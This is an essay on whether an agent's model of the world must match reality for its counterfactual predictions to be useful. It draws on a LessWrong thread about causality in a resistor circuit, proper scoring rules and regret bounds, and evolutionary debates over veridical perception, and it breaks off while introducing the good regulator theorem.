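# Whether a map must match the territory for its counterfactual predictions to be useful

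## The argument and the terms it uses

An agent choosing among several actions needs some idea of where each would lead. It will take only one, so it cannot check its predictions about the others by waiting to see what happens. A common-sense answer is that the agent still isn't free to believe whatever it likes about those other actions, because its predictions come from its general model of the world, and a model that matches the world is useful for almost anything an agent might want.

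The answer in this form comes from a comment that John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2019) left under his post *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* on the discussion forum LessWrong. The answer is three sentences long and contains several claims that need separate support.

The map is an agent's model of the world, and the territory is the world itself. A contour line belongs to the map and a hillside to the territory. The essay *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* points out that the distinction comes with a correspondence theory of truth, in which a proposition is true to the extent that it represents reality accurately. People disagree about whether causation belongs to the map or the territory. *No Causation without Reification* puts it entirely in the map. The opposite intuition is that a dropped match starts a fire whether or not anybody has a model of fires.

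A counterfactual prediction is a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, under a condition that need not be true, such as "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives an example in which the condition can be true. If Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he shows now, and one can assert this as evidence that he did swallow it.

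### Learning a value and setting it

A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. Pushing the needle down with a finger would not cause a storm, because the needle does not affect the weather.

Suppose a storm follows on 20 days in 100, and the barometer needle reads low on 18 of those days and on 8 of the 80 calm days. Someone who sees that the needle is low should expect a storm with probability 18/26, or about 69%. Forcing the needle down reveals nothing about the air pressure, so someone who does that should stay at 20%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes these cases. P(storm | needle = low) is the probability of a storm on learning that the needle is low. P(storm | do(needle = low)) is the probability under an intervention, in which someone sets the needle low from outside without otherwise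 changing what normally determines its position.

The difference matters for choice because it affects how good an agent expects things to be. Let U be 100 for a calm day and 0 for a storm. The needle reads high on 74 days in 100, of which 72 are calm, so an agent that learns the needle is high expects a U of about 97. If the agent sets the needle high itself, it should expect 80, the same as if it had left the barometer alone. The conditional expectation E(U | a) is the value the agent expects on learning that it takes action *a*, and the counterfactual expectation E(U | do(a)) is the value it expects on supposing that it takes *a*. The two can differ when something that influences the choice also influences the outcome by another route.

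To work out the second quantity, an agent needs a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each variable when somebody sets the others by intervention. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a philosophical blog post, uses the example of a bet on a coin. Let B be 1 if you bet, H be 1 if the coin lands heads, and W be 1 if you win, and let each be 0 otherwise. Then W = B × H. Suppose you did not bet and the coin landed heads, so you won nothing. If we set B to 1 and leave H unchanged, the equation gives W = 1, so you would have won if you had bet. The equation counts as causal because it still holds however somebody sets B and H.

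In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) ask what could justify the assumption that an agent's own action is an intervention in this sense. They start with a simpler decision model that only assigns each action a distribution over outcomes.

A barometer's needle is strongly correlated with storms but has no influence on them. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that the reverse can happen in control systems, which hold some variable steady against disturbances. In these systems, variables with a strong causal connection can have correlations indistinguishable from zero. For example, a car's throttle has a large effect on its speed, but when cruise control is on during a drive over hills, the throttle moves a great deal and the speed hardly changes. Somebody who had only a record of the drive, and inferred causes from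 correlations, would conclude that the throttle does not affect the speed.

### One resistor, two supplies

Wentworth's main example came from another user, steve2152. A 1 kΩ resistor connected to a 1 V supply has 1 V across it and 1 mA through it. The same resistor connected to a constant 1 mA source has the same voltage and current. An engineer would say that the voltage causes the current in the first circuit and that the current causes the voltage in the second.

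Ohm's law, V = IR, does not specify whether voltage causes current or current causes voltage. The University of Central Florida's *Chapter 20 Electric Current, Resistance, and Ohm's Law*, from a physics textbook, says within a few lines both that current produces the voltage drop across a resistor and that the voltage source is like a pump whose pressure difference causes the current. From cases like this, steve2152 concluded that people think about causation in a way that is not rooted in physics, and that they would be worse off if they had to stick to physics.

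Wentworth answered that the circuits differ in what they would do. Take out the resistor and put in one of 2 kΩ. A battery fixes the voltage and leaves one to calculate the current, as a teaching problem, the University of Maryland's *Constant current source*, explains, while a constant current source fixes the current and leaves one to calculate the voltage. So the readings part company:

| Supply | With 1 kΩ | After the swap to 2 kΩ |
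|---|---|---|
| 1 V voltage supply | 1 V, 1 mA | 1 V, 0.5 mA |
| 1 mA current supply | 1 V, 1 mA | 2 V, 1 mA |

Let *s* be the setting of the knob on the supply. The causal model for the first circuit is V = s and I = V/R. For the second it is I = s and V = IR. Both models imply Ohm's law, and they give the same values with a 1 kΩ resistor in place. Their predictions differ under the intervention do(R = 2 kΩ). Someone who used the current-supply model on the voltage supply would expect 2 V and 1 mA after the swap, double the true values. The power dissipated as heat in the resistor is the product of voltage and current, so they would expect 2 mW, four times the actual 0.5 mW.

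The resistor alone doesn't determine which model is right. Wentworth stresses that the territory has to include the supply, since the supply determines what a swap would do. This is a small case of an old puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. To judge that a match would have lit if struck, one holds some background facts fixed (there was oxygen in the room) and lets others change (the match is unlit). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the natural way to choose which facts to keep is to ask which would still hold if someone had struck the match, and that is another counterfactual. Likewise, in the circuits one has to know whether the voltage or the current stays the same when the resistance changes. That depends on what the supply would do under a different load, which is also a counterfactual.

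Several readers of the post disliked the example for other reasons. Ruby, who had studied some electrical engineering, pointed out that a real current source typically adjusts its own voltage to keep the current constant, so voltage still causes current inside the device. The user clone of saturn replied that constant-voltage sources are just as much an idealisation, and under enough load begin to behave like current sources. Bucky suggested two types of hydraulic pump that need no feedback loop, one delivering a constant flow and the other a roughly constant pressure. FactorialCode preferred to draw no arrow between voltage and current, and to let a description of the whole circuit determine both at once.

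These are reasonable worries about how to draw the model, but they don't change the numbers in the table. FactorialCode's treatment gives the same answers about the swap because the description of the circuit includes the supply. Wentworth granted that an abstract causal model may differ from the underlying physics; his other example was a thermostat. He still thought that some abstract models are right and others wrong, in a sense that nobody had yet defined precisely.

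### The objection to "can"

In the post, Wentworth classed the answers about the swap as properties of the territory because we can swap the resistor and see what happens. Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the word "can". Unless somebody actually makes the swap, "we can swap it and see" means that if we swapped it, we would see a certain result, which grounds one counterfactual in another.

Philosophers have often analysed ability in these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to David Hume and G. E. Moore the idea that a person is able to do something if she would succeed if she tried. The analysis is controversial, but anyone who rejects it still has to explain why abilities and counterfactuals are so closely connected. Swapping the resistor also leaves some of the difficulty in place, because it only gives a reading from a later time. What the circuit would have read with the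 new resistor at noon, when the 1 kΩ resistor was in place, still has to be inferred, although the inference is very safe.

Wentworth conceded the point. He was surprised that nobody had raised it sooner, called it basically the right argument to make, and agreed that counterfactuals ultimately have to be in the map. But he denied that this makes them nearly as subjective as it seems to. "A map has to match the territory in order to be useful," he wrote, and a map that does match is an "instrumentally convergent" tool, meaning it helps with a wide variety of objectives. That already puts major constraints on an agent's probabilities and, in his view, on its counterfactuals too.

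In a neighbouring thread, Charlie Steiner suggested how to state what remains in the territory after the concession. He said it may be an objective fact that agents of a kind that includes humans make better predictions when they follow certain rules for building causal models. Whether a particular agent's map follows those rules is then a fact about the map. Wentworth hoped to avoid referring to agents. He said that if the circuit is left in the woods, animals will sometimes bump the knob and temperature changes will alter the resistance. But he did not think that "which counterfactuals actually happen sometimes" could be the basic criterion, and he had no alternative.

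### Taking the reply apart

The reply comes to this:

- *Use requires a match.* A map that does not match the territory is not useful.
- *A match serves many objectives.* An agent with a matching map is well placed to pursue a wide range of goals.
- *The world therefore constrains subjective counterfactuals.* Counterfactual predictions are in the agent's map, but the agent cannot fill them in as it pleases.

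The argument claims both that a match between map and territory is *sufficient* for the map to be useful, at least over a wide range of objectives, and that a match is *necessary*. Neither claim implies the other. The constraint on counterfactuals depends mostly on necessity, because if badly matched maps were just as useful, an agent would lose nothing by having one.

A map does not always have to match the territory for its counterfactual predictions to be useful. Someone who only wants to know what the meters read while the 1 kΩ resistor stays in place can have entirely the wrong model of the supply. Her map is wrong about what would happen if the resistor were swapped, but it serves her purpose perfectly. If "match" means agreement in whatever respects the purpose depends on, then the claim that a map must match is true almost by definition, and it constrains only the counterfactual predictions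 her purpose depends on, which are few in this case. The claim is more worth arguing about for an agent that has many different objectives or does not yet know which objectives it will have. Such an agent may need a map that is right about a great deal, including swaps, but the comment gives no argument for this substantive claim.

Saying that an accurate belief would be useful is also different from saying that its usefulness will make the belief accurate. An engineer who is about to change a resistor would benefit from the right model of her supply, but to get it she has to read the label, try a second resistor, or hear from somebody who did. If all she has is a year of readings at 1 kΩ, both models fit them equally well, and needing the right one doesn't help her tell which it is. Some process has to carry information from the territory into the map. This could be learning from evidence,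 or selection if agents with bad maps fail and drop out. Both depend on the error making a difference to something that actually happens.

"Constrains" could mean that an agent which wants a useful map has a reason to prefer some counterfactual predictions to others, or, more strongly, that agents will in fact come to hold those predictions. The remark that matching maps are useful supports the weaker reading fairly directly, but the stronger reading needs a process that leads agents to those predictions, which the argument doesn't supply.

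Wentworth concedes that counterfactuals are not in the territory, which leaves it unclear what a counterfactual prediction matches. It can't match the reading after a swap that nobody makes. Richard Kennaway, in another comment under Wentworth's post, used a steam engine to suggest an answer. With the steam connected, the piston drives the flywheel; with the steam off, he can turn the flywheel by hand and it will drive the piston. He wrote that his knowledge of the linkages is in his map, but the linkages are also in the territory, and the map works by having a similar structure. On that account, a counterfactual prediction is accurate indirectly, because it follows from a model that matches things that are really there, such as the feedback circuit inside a current source. How tight the constraint is then depends on whether two agents could agree about all of those things and still disagree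 about the swap.

### Whether to drop counterfactuals

The commenter Shmi wanted to abandon counterfactuals because they are about changing a past that nobody can change, while an agent wants to affect the future. Shmi would replace the question of what the system would do if we did X with the question of what it will do in a similar setup if I do X. The second question is well posed, on this view, because the future is unknown and the agent may really do X. For the circuit, the prediction becomes "if I take this setup and change the resistor, I will measure the following." Cause and effect then appear only in whichever model is convenient. Statisticians have had related aims. Philip Dawid published "Causal inference without counterfactuals" in 2000, and *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) sets out an approach to causation based on principles of decision.

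Wentworth replied that avoiding counterfactuals is not an option. He wanted foundations for game theory, in which a player's moves depend on what she expects would happen after moves that nobody ends up making. For example, a kidnapper takes a child and threatens to shoot unless the parents pay a ransom. The parents are going to pay, but to decide that, they need beliefs about what would happen if they didn't. Before taking the child, the kidnapper also had to consider what would happen without the kidnapping.

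Shmi saw nothing counterfactual in the parents' choice, since paying and not paying are two possible futures. Wentworth then stated an assumption he had been relying on, that the parents and the kidnapper are made of atoms and are deterministic for this purpose, so they will take only one of the "possible" actions. The parents were never going to refuse, but they still had to evaluate refusing.

The kidnapping example requires the parents to have a belief about what would happen if they refused. Whether they had the power to refuse is a separate question, so the appeal to determinism does not require an argument about free will. The difficulty about free will is that, if the past and the laws of nature fix every action, it is hard to see how anyone could have done otherwise. Philosophers who think that free will is compatible with determinism have to explain how, or deny that choice requires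 the ability to do otherwise.

Part of the dispute is about the word "counterfactual". Shmi held that, on the standard definition, future possibilities are never counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which Shmi quoted in support, now uses the term more broadly, for conditionals about hypothetical possibilities, including forward-looking ones such as "if Bob were to dance, Leland would dance". It also describes causal decision theory as a theory that uses counterfactuals. That theory recommends the action that would most likely bring about good outcomes if performed. The broader usage includes the options an agent considers but does not take. The commenter TAG made the more important point that the method is the same either way. The equation for the current gives the same output for 2 kΩ whether somebody made the swap yesterday, will make it tomorrow, or never makes it.

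Shmi allowed that the two questions can coincide, but still objected to backward-looking ones, such as what would have happened if Martin Luther King had died when he was stabbed in 1958. Shmi thought these had little value except to writers of alternative history. TAG answered that asking what a different decision would have led to can improve how one decides. Experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give some evidence for this. People who used certain kinds of counterfactual thinking after an event to form plans did better in related situations later, while those who dwelt on how things could have been worse, or did no counterfactual thinking, did not improve. Shmi could accept this, since the benefit came in later situations that resembled the first.

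Rewording the question in terms of "a similar setup" works well for resistors, because anyone can put one back in the circuit tomorrow. The parents will not go through a series of kidnappings from which to learn what follows a refusal. If they pay, later events may never show whether they were right about what would have happened had they refused, even if we call that outcome a possible future.

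## Why one purpose tolerates a false model and many purposes do not

An agent that makes a single choice only needs its map to put the best option first. Suppose an engineer believes the 1 V supply is a constant current source, and will fit a 2 kΩ resistor as long as it gives off less than 3 mW of heat. Her model predicts 2 mW instead of the actual 0.5 mW, but she is still right to fit the resistor. Now suppose she wants whichever of a 1 kΩ and a 2 kΩ resistor runs cooler. Her model predicts 1 mW for the 1 kΩ resistor and 2 mW for the 2 kΩ one, so she chooses the 1 kΩ resistor, which actually gives off twice as much heat as the other. The same error affects her choice only in the second case, because there it reverses the order of her options.

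### One decision

Let V(a) be the true value of option *a*. This is the counterfactual expectation E(U | do(a)), worked out with the right causal model and the right chances, where a chance is a probability that belongs to the world and not to somebody's beliefs. Let M(a) be the value that the agent's map gives to *a*, and suppose that no M(a) is wrong by more than ε. The agent picks the option *k* with the highest M. The option that is really best is *b*. Then:

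V(k) ≥ M(k) − ε ≥ M(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

The outer steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because the agent ranked *k* at least as high as *b*. So the agent's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available choice, is at most 2ε. The regret can come close to this bound. If *b* is worth 10 and *k* is worth 8.1, a map whose estimates are 9 for *b* and 9.05 for *k* has no error larger than 1, but an agent that follows it chooses *k* and has a regret of 1.9.

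The bound gives good support to the claim that a matching map serves many objectives. Let δ be the largest error in the map's probability for any event that could follow any of the agent's acts. If an objective scores outcomes between 0 and 1, the map's estimate of an act's value is off by at most δ, and the regret is at most 2δ. Both limits are the same for every such objective, so a map with a small δ is convergently useful in a fairly literal sense.

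For a single decision, a map that closely matches the territory is enough to choose well, but an agent can also choose well without one. A map that overrates every option by a million leads to the same choice as a perfect map. So does a map that is wildly wrong about the bad options, as long as it rates none of them highest.

The inequality also shows that an agent can go wrong by overrating the option it picks or by underrating the best one. Underrating the best option is an error in a counterfactual prediction, since the agent does not take that option, so it may never discover the mistake.

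### A ticket at many prices

Two maps that lead to the same choice in one decision can lead to different choices in others. Suppose a ticket costs *c* and pays 1 if some event occurs. The event has probability p = 0.7, but the agent believes the probability is q = 0.5. Buying the ticket is worth p − c on average and not buying it is worth 0, so the agent should buy at any price below 0.7, but it buys only at prices below 0.5.

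| Price | Best act | What the agent does | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | buy | buys | 0 |
| 0.55 | buy | declines | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | buy | declines | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | decline | declines | 0 |

The regret is greatest just above 0.5, where the agent passes up an average gain of nearly 0.2, and it shrinks steadily to nothing at 0.7. On a graph of regret against price, this makes a triangle with a base of 0.2 and a height of 0.2. If all prices from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average regret is the area of the triangle, which is 0.02. In general:

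average regret = ∫ from q to p of (p − c) dc = (p − q)²/2

An agent that overestimates the event's probability makes bad purchases instead of missing good ones, but the formula is the same. The average loss is zero only when q = p. Many wrong beliefs do as well as the true one at any single price, but none does as well over the whole range of prices. This supports the claim that a map *must* match the territory, at least for one number in the map.

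However, an agent near the truth gains little from more accuracy, because the formula squares the error. Errors of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01 lead to average losses of 0.02, 0.005 and 0.00005. If getting closer takes any time or effort, the agent has a reason to stop short of the exact value.

### Accuracy as average success

Mark Schervish proved a general version of the ticket result in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). The result concerns scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a probability depending on whether the event occurs. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule is *proper* if people minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other number gives them a larger expected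 penalty.

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that almost any decision yields a proper scoring rule, in which a belief's penalty is the loss that results from the act it recommends. The act your own belief recommends has the lowest expected loss as you see it, so you can't expect to do better by acting on a different belief. But you may expect to do equally well, because many beliefs recommend the same act.

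In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) gives the example of Alice deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing otherwise. She should take it if her degree of belief, or credence, in rain is above 2/5. For this decision, a credence of 41% is as good as one of 99%. The resulting scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper.

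Schervish's theorem puts such decisions together. Each has a threshold *c*, like the price of the ticket or Alice's 2/5, and w(c) is the weight that decisions with this threshold receive. An agent with credence *q* then incurs these penalties:

- *If the event occurs:* ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc. The agent has declined every ticket dearer than *q*, and on each it would have gained 1 − c.
- *If it does not occur:* ∫ from 0 to q of c w(c) dc. The agent has bought every ticket cheaper than *q* and lost the price.

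Under some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule has this form for some choice of weights. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that the rule is strictly proper if the weights are positive almost everywhere. Equal weights of 1 give half the Brier score, so the 0.02 from the ticket is half of how much worse a credence of 0.5 scores on average than one of 0.7. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and loosely compares it to the Fourier transform, which represents a complicated signal as a sum of simple waves.

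Levinstein uses the theorem to explain why accuracy is worth having. Some epistemologists hold that accuracy is the only thing that makes beliefs epistemically good, and derive rules of rational belief from this. Their arguments mostly need a strictly proper measure of inaccuracy, and it is hard to see why accuracy alone should require one. The plain distance between a credence and the truth looks like a perfectly good measure, but it can rate absurd beliefs as more accurate than sensible ones. Suppose one ball will be drawn from an urn containing a red, a green and a blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, an agent who gives each colour a credence of 0 is off by a total of 1, while an agent who sensibly gives each colour 1/3 is off by a total of 4/3.

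Levinstein starts from practice instead. Alice doesn't yet know which decisions she will face, so she values a credence by the losses she expects from acting on it. She weights each threshold by the probability density of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes. By Schervish's theorem, her scoring rule is then proper, and it is strictly proper if she leaves open that she might face any threshold. On this view, accuracy is valuable because it is a proxy for success in decisions she can't yet foresee.

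### Thresholds that never come up

How much an agent gains from accuracy depends on the weights *w(c)*, which reflect the decisions the agent expects to face. For an event with chance *p*, an agent with credence *q* has an average regret of |p − c| w(c), summed over the thresholds *c* between *q* and *p*. If nobody offers a ticket at a price between 0.4 and 0.8, every credence in that range leads to the same purchases, and an agent at 0.5 has no practical reason to move to 0.7. More decisions don't help unless their thresholds differ, so a thousand tickets at 0.3 would still give the agent no reason to correct the error.

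Levinstein derives strict propriety from the condition that the agent rules out no threshold, but a very unlikely threshold gives the agent little reason to correct an error. If only one ticket in a million has a price between 0.5 and 0.7, the mistaken agent loses at most 0.2 millionths per ticket on average.

On his view, a credence of .01 that your house will burn down next year differs greatly in practice from one of .0001, because at .01 you would pay much more for insurance. When the probabilities are small enough, such differences stop mattering, and he treats 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ as equivalent for practical purposes. For rain, it mostly matters whether your credence is above or below one half. You are much more likely to have to bet on rain than on whether the Sahara contains an odd number of grains of sand.

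The choice of weights can greatly change how bad an error is. With equal weights, believing 0.5 when the chance is 0.7 gives a loss of 0.02, about 400 times the loss from believing 0.0001 when the chance is 0.01. The logarithmic score uses weights of 1/(c(1 − c)), which are large near 0 and 1. Under those weights the losses are about 0.082 and 0.036, so the first error is only a little over twice as bad. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining probabilities from different sources, found that in a simulated betting game the threshold losses added up with logarithmic weights matched every rule's shortfall to four decimal places. Equal weights can rank the rules differently.

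Which evidence is worth gathering also depends on the purpose. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice gives her team an even chance of winning tonight. She can either find out who is pitching, which will move her credence to .75 or .25, or consult a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the winner and otherwise tells her nothing. On the Brier score, she expects a penalty of .1875 after the first and .2 after the second, so she should find out who is pitching. On the logarithmic score, the expected penalties are about .56 and .55, so she should consult the source.

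Some comparisons come out the same for all purposes. Levinstein points out that a well-run poll of 5,000 voters is always preferable to one of 50. Or suppose Alice would adopt either Bob's or Carol's credence if she heard it, and knows that Bob's will be .6 or .4 while Carol's will be .8 or .2. Carol's credence is then more accurate in expectation under every strictly proper scoring rule. One map can therefore be better than another for a wide range of objectives, but only some pairs of maps can be ranked this way. When two maps are each sharper about different matters, which one is better depends on the objectives.

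Levinstein also sets aside decisions in which the act affects the event. He says that your credence that you'll get a promotion differs from your credence that you'll get it supposing you bribe your boss, and that the two have different values. Counterfactual predictions are of the second kind, so his argument does not directly cover them.

The ticket example can be adapted to actions. Suppose an action would produce a prize worth 1 with chance *p*, and the alternative is a certain payment of *c*. An agent that puts the chance at *q* takes the action when *q* is above *c*, and its average regret over payments from 0 to 1 is again (p − q)²/2. But this result requires an alternative whose value the agent knows. If the agent always has to choose between two uncertain actions, with a side payment of varying size for taking the second, it only needs to know the difference between their chances.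 A map that puts the chances at 0.7 and 0.4 leads to the same choice at every side payment as one that puts them at 0.6 and 0.3. How accurate a counterfactual prediction must be therefore depends on what the agent can compare it with.

### Perception tuned to payoff

Natural selection might give agents accurate credences, but the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that it tunes perception to payoffs, and that the resulting percepts need not resemble the world at all. On their interface theory, percepts are like the icons on a computer desktop, which are useful because they hide the computer's workings. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural Selection and Veridical Perception*, add that an interface needs less information than a faithful picture and so saves time and energy.

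The argument depends on payoffs that do not simply rise with the quantity of something. An animal can die of thirst from too little water or drown in too much. If it has only a few percepts, "about right" and "wrong amount" will help it more than "less" and "more".

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which appeared in 2021, turned this into a theorem. Their organisms choose between territories that they know only through their percepts. Two strategies compete:

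- *Truth* takes each percept, finds the single state of the world that most probably caused it, and compares the payoffs of those states.
- *Fitness-only* takes each percept, averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused it, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the percept with the highest average.

In the worked example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3. The food worth 20 has a probability of 1/7, and the others have 3/7 each. The foods cause two percepts with different probabilities. The first percept most probably comes from the food worth 4, and the second from the food worth 3. An organism using the Truth strategy considers only these most probable foods, so it chooses the first percept and gets an average payoff of 5. An organism using the Fitness-only strategy compares average payoffs and chooses the second percept, which averages 6.6 because there is a 1 in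 5 chance that it comes from the food worth 20.

According to the theorem, Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction with probability at least (n − 3)/(n − 1) "over all possible fitness functions and a priori measures", where *n* is the number of percepts the organism has. The bound is one third with 4 percepts, 80% with 11, and 98% with 101.

The proof starts with the definition of Fitness-only, under which an organism prefers the percept with the highest expected payoff. The strategy's advantage can fail only if both organisms prefer the same percept and so compete for one territory. Prakash and colleagues count *n* ways for the preferences to coincide against n(n − 1)/2 ways of pairing territories, which gives a probability of 2/(n − 1) for a coincidence. The count is questionable because it treats the pairings as equally likely, although both strategies depend on the same payoffs, which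 is a reason to expect the preferences to coincide.

A more serious difficulty is that Fitness-only also relies on the truth, since both strategies start from the same correct probabilities for the states of the world. Truth keeps only the most probable state, whereas Fitness-only uses the whole distribution. The kind of agent Levinstein describes, who has accurate credences and wants to maximise expected value, would follow Fitness-only. So the theorem is a good argument against acting on one's single best guess, but a much weaker one against having an accurate probabilistic map.

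A defender of the interface theory could reply that an animal doesn't need to do the calculation, because it could inherit a preference for the second percept without knowing anything about the three foods. This works as long as the payoffs stay fixed. But suppose the rare food spoils and its payoff drops from 20 to 2. The average payoff then falls to about 3.6 for the first percept and 3 for the second. An animal with only the inherited preference now makes the worse choice, while one that knows how probable each food is, given the percept, can work out the new averages and switch.

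Prakash and colleagues answer the objection that payoffs change by saying that both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment, so the result of the comparison doesn't change. That is true of Fitness-only as they define it, because it recalculates using the current payoffs. It can do this only because it has the probabilities of the underlying states. The answer doesn't apply to an animal that has only a stored ranking of its percepts.

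### Organisms whose goals vary

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested what happens when one perceptual system has to serve several goals. They illustrate the idea with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. The frog can perceive very fresh and very salty pools as the same and still choose the right pools for its eggs. But if it also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water, it will go to the wrong pools when it is hungry.

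Berke and colleagues reused most of the set-up of the earlier interface-theory games in their simulations. The world contained 11 resources in a fixed order, and an organism's perceptual system coloured each one red or green. The researchers counted a colouring as veridical if it respected the order, with all the reds on one side and all the greens on the other. Only about 1% of the possible colourings meet this condition. Each payoff function assigned the 11 resources values for one task, and no function rose or fell steadily across the whole order.

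Each run started with 1,000 organisms with random colourings and lasted 1,500 generations. In each of 100 rounds per generation, an organism faced between 2 and 11 of the resources and a payoff function drawn from the set for that run. It knew which function applied, worked out whether red or green resources would give a higher payoff on average, and took a resource of that colour. Its colouring stayed the same from task to task. Organisms then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, and each colour an offspring inherited had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping. The researchers did 1,000 runs for each number of payoff functions and recorded how often the most common colouring at the end was veridical.

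| Payoff functions in the run | Runs that ended with a veridical colouring in the lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | a majority |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one payoff function, the simulations largely reproduced the earlier result. Even the 8% were partly accidental, because the valuable resources happened to lie towards one end of the line, so a colouring tuned to payoff also respected the order.

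Going from one task to five made very little difference, but the researchers had drawn the payoff functions at random, and many were similar. In a second set of simulations, they used two tasks and varied how far the payoff functions overlapped. When the overlap was almost complete, 90% of runs ended with a non-veridical colouring. When it was about a half, 91% ended with a veridical one, and when it was about a tenth, all of them did. Two very different tasks therefore favoured veridical colourings far more than five random ones did. The tickets behave in the same way, since a spread of prices, rather than a large number of tickets, corrects a wrong credence.

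Calling these organisms' perception "veridical" overstates its accuracy. In the runs with 2,000 tasks, 82% of the organisms split the line as evenly as they could, with five resources in one colour and six in the other. Such an organism can tell the low end from the high end, but it can't tell the first resource from the fifth. Berke and colleagues found that an organism with two percepts and many different tasks usually does best by making one coarse distinction that matches the order of the resources. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that varied goals "lead us to perceive the world as it is, after all".

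The result depends on the colouring staying the same when the goal changes. If a frog could see pools one way when laying eggs and another way when hungry, it could have a separate interface for each purpose. Psychologists disagree about whether goals can alter perception in this way. Berke and colleagues leave the question open and make their argument conditional on perception not changing with goals. They add that a perceptual system with more dimensions than the organism has tasks could use a different dimension for each task. The result also requires nearby resources to have similar payoffs. If payoffs varied randomly along the line, they would expect no colouring to do better than any other.

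They are willing to accept the interface theory for an organism with few goals. A dung beetle, they suggest, may have only one use for its ball of dung.

### Later replies

Interface theorists have continued to make the original argument. *Fusions of Consciousness* (2023) rejects the idea that perceiving the truth must make an organism fitter. *Interfacing consciousness* (2024) points out that payoffs depend on the organism, its condition and the kind of action as well as on the world, and concludes that payoff functions do not in general preserve the world's structure. It relies here on *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020), which asks whether selection would lead perception to reproduce structures such as orders and symmetries.

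Perception can preserve a structure even when payoff functions do not. No payoff function in the simulations by Berke and colleagues preserved the order of the resources, but organisms that preserved the order won once there were enough different functions. The simulations do not test a more radical part of the interface theory, though. Its proponents doubt that the world has anything like the objects and structures we perceive, whereas the simulations assume a world with 11 resources in order.

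Angelucci and colleagues make a related reply about changing environments in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*. In their model, picking up information that seems useless now raises an organism's fitness, up to a point, because circumstances may change. This holds even if the organism uses no more bits than one that doesn't pick up that information. They conclude that partly accurate perception would generally be more successful.

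The most general treatment is by Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint that replaces the simulations with proofs. A task assigns a value to every state of the world, and tasks come up with various probabilities. An encoding assigns a percept to each state and stays the same for all tasks. For any two states *s* and *t*, Dalla Riva defines a distance as the average, over tasks *f*, of the squared difference in their values:

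σ²(s, t) = E[(f(s) − f(t))²]

If this distance is zero, the states have the same value on practically every task, and the organism can give them the same percept without losing accuracy. If it is positive, merging them makes the organism's estimates of value worse on average. He proves that an encoding loses no accuracy exactly when it merges only states at distance zero, a property he calls *ecological veridicality*. Adding tasks can create distinctions that the organism needs, but can never remove one.

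This fits much of what both sides found. With one task, an organism can merge any states that have the same value, however different they are otherwise, as the interface theory predicts. With many tasks, it has to keep more states apart, if it has enough percepts to do so. If it has too few, the best it can do is merge the states that differ least, giving more weight to common states and important tasks. The organisms with two colours are in this position whenever their tasks require more than two distinctions. They cannot be veridical by Dalla Riva's stricter standard.

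His requirement is stronger than choice alone would justify, because his organisms must estimate the value of each state and are penalized more for larger errors. If two states are worth 5 and 6 and the only alternative is always worth 0, an organism that merges them will estimate their values wrongly but always choose correctly. Dalla Riva notes that the qualitative result holds for any strictly proper loss, but a single decision, as with Alice's umbrella, usually gives a loss that is not strictly proper. His theorem also implies that if task values come from a continuous distribution, one task is almost certain to give every state a different value, so an organism would need to tell all the states apart to serve a single goal. For the same to hold for choices, the alternatives must again vary enough that small differences in value change what the organism should do.

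In the models on both sides, the organisms also know what each resource would be worth to them if they took it. Having varied goals favors organisms that perceive accurately what is there, but the predictions about what their actions would bring about are built into the models. An agent that needs several steps to reach its goals has to get those predictions from its own map. Separate theorems cover agents with many such goals.

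## What an agent with many goals must know about its environment

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that anything that controls a system as well and as simply as possible must be a model of that system. They concluded that engineers who design controllers must make models, and so must a brain that keeps its owner alive. This would support the claim that a useful map has to match the territory, but their proof shows much less.

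### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby's examples include an airport control tower and a hunter aiming at a pheasant. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response, and Z the outcome that S and R together produce. Conant and Ashby define regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

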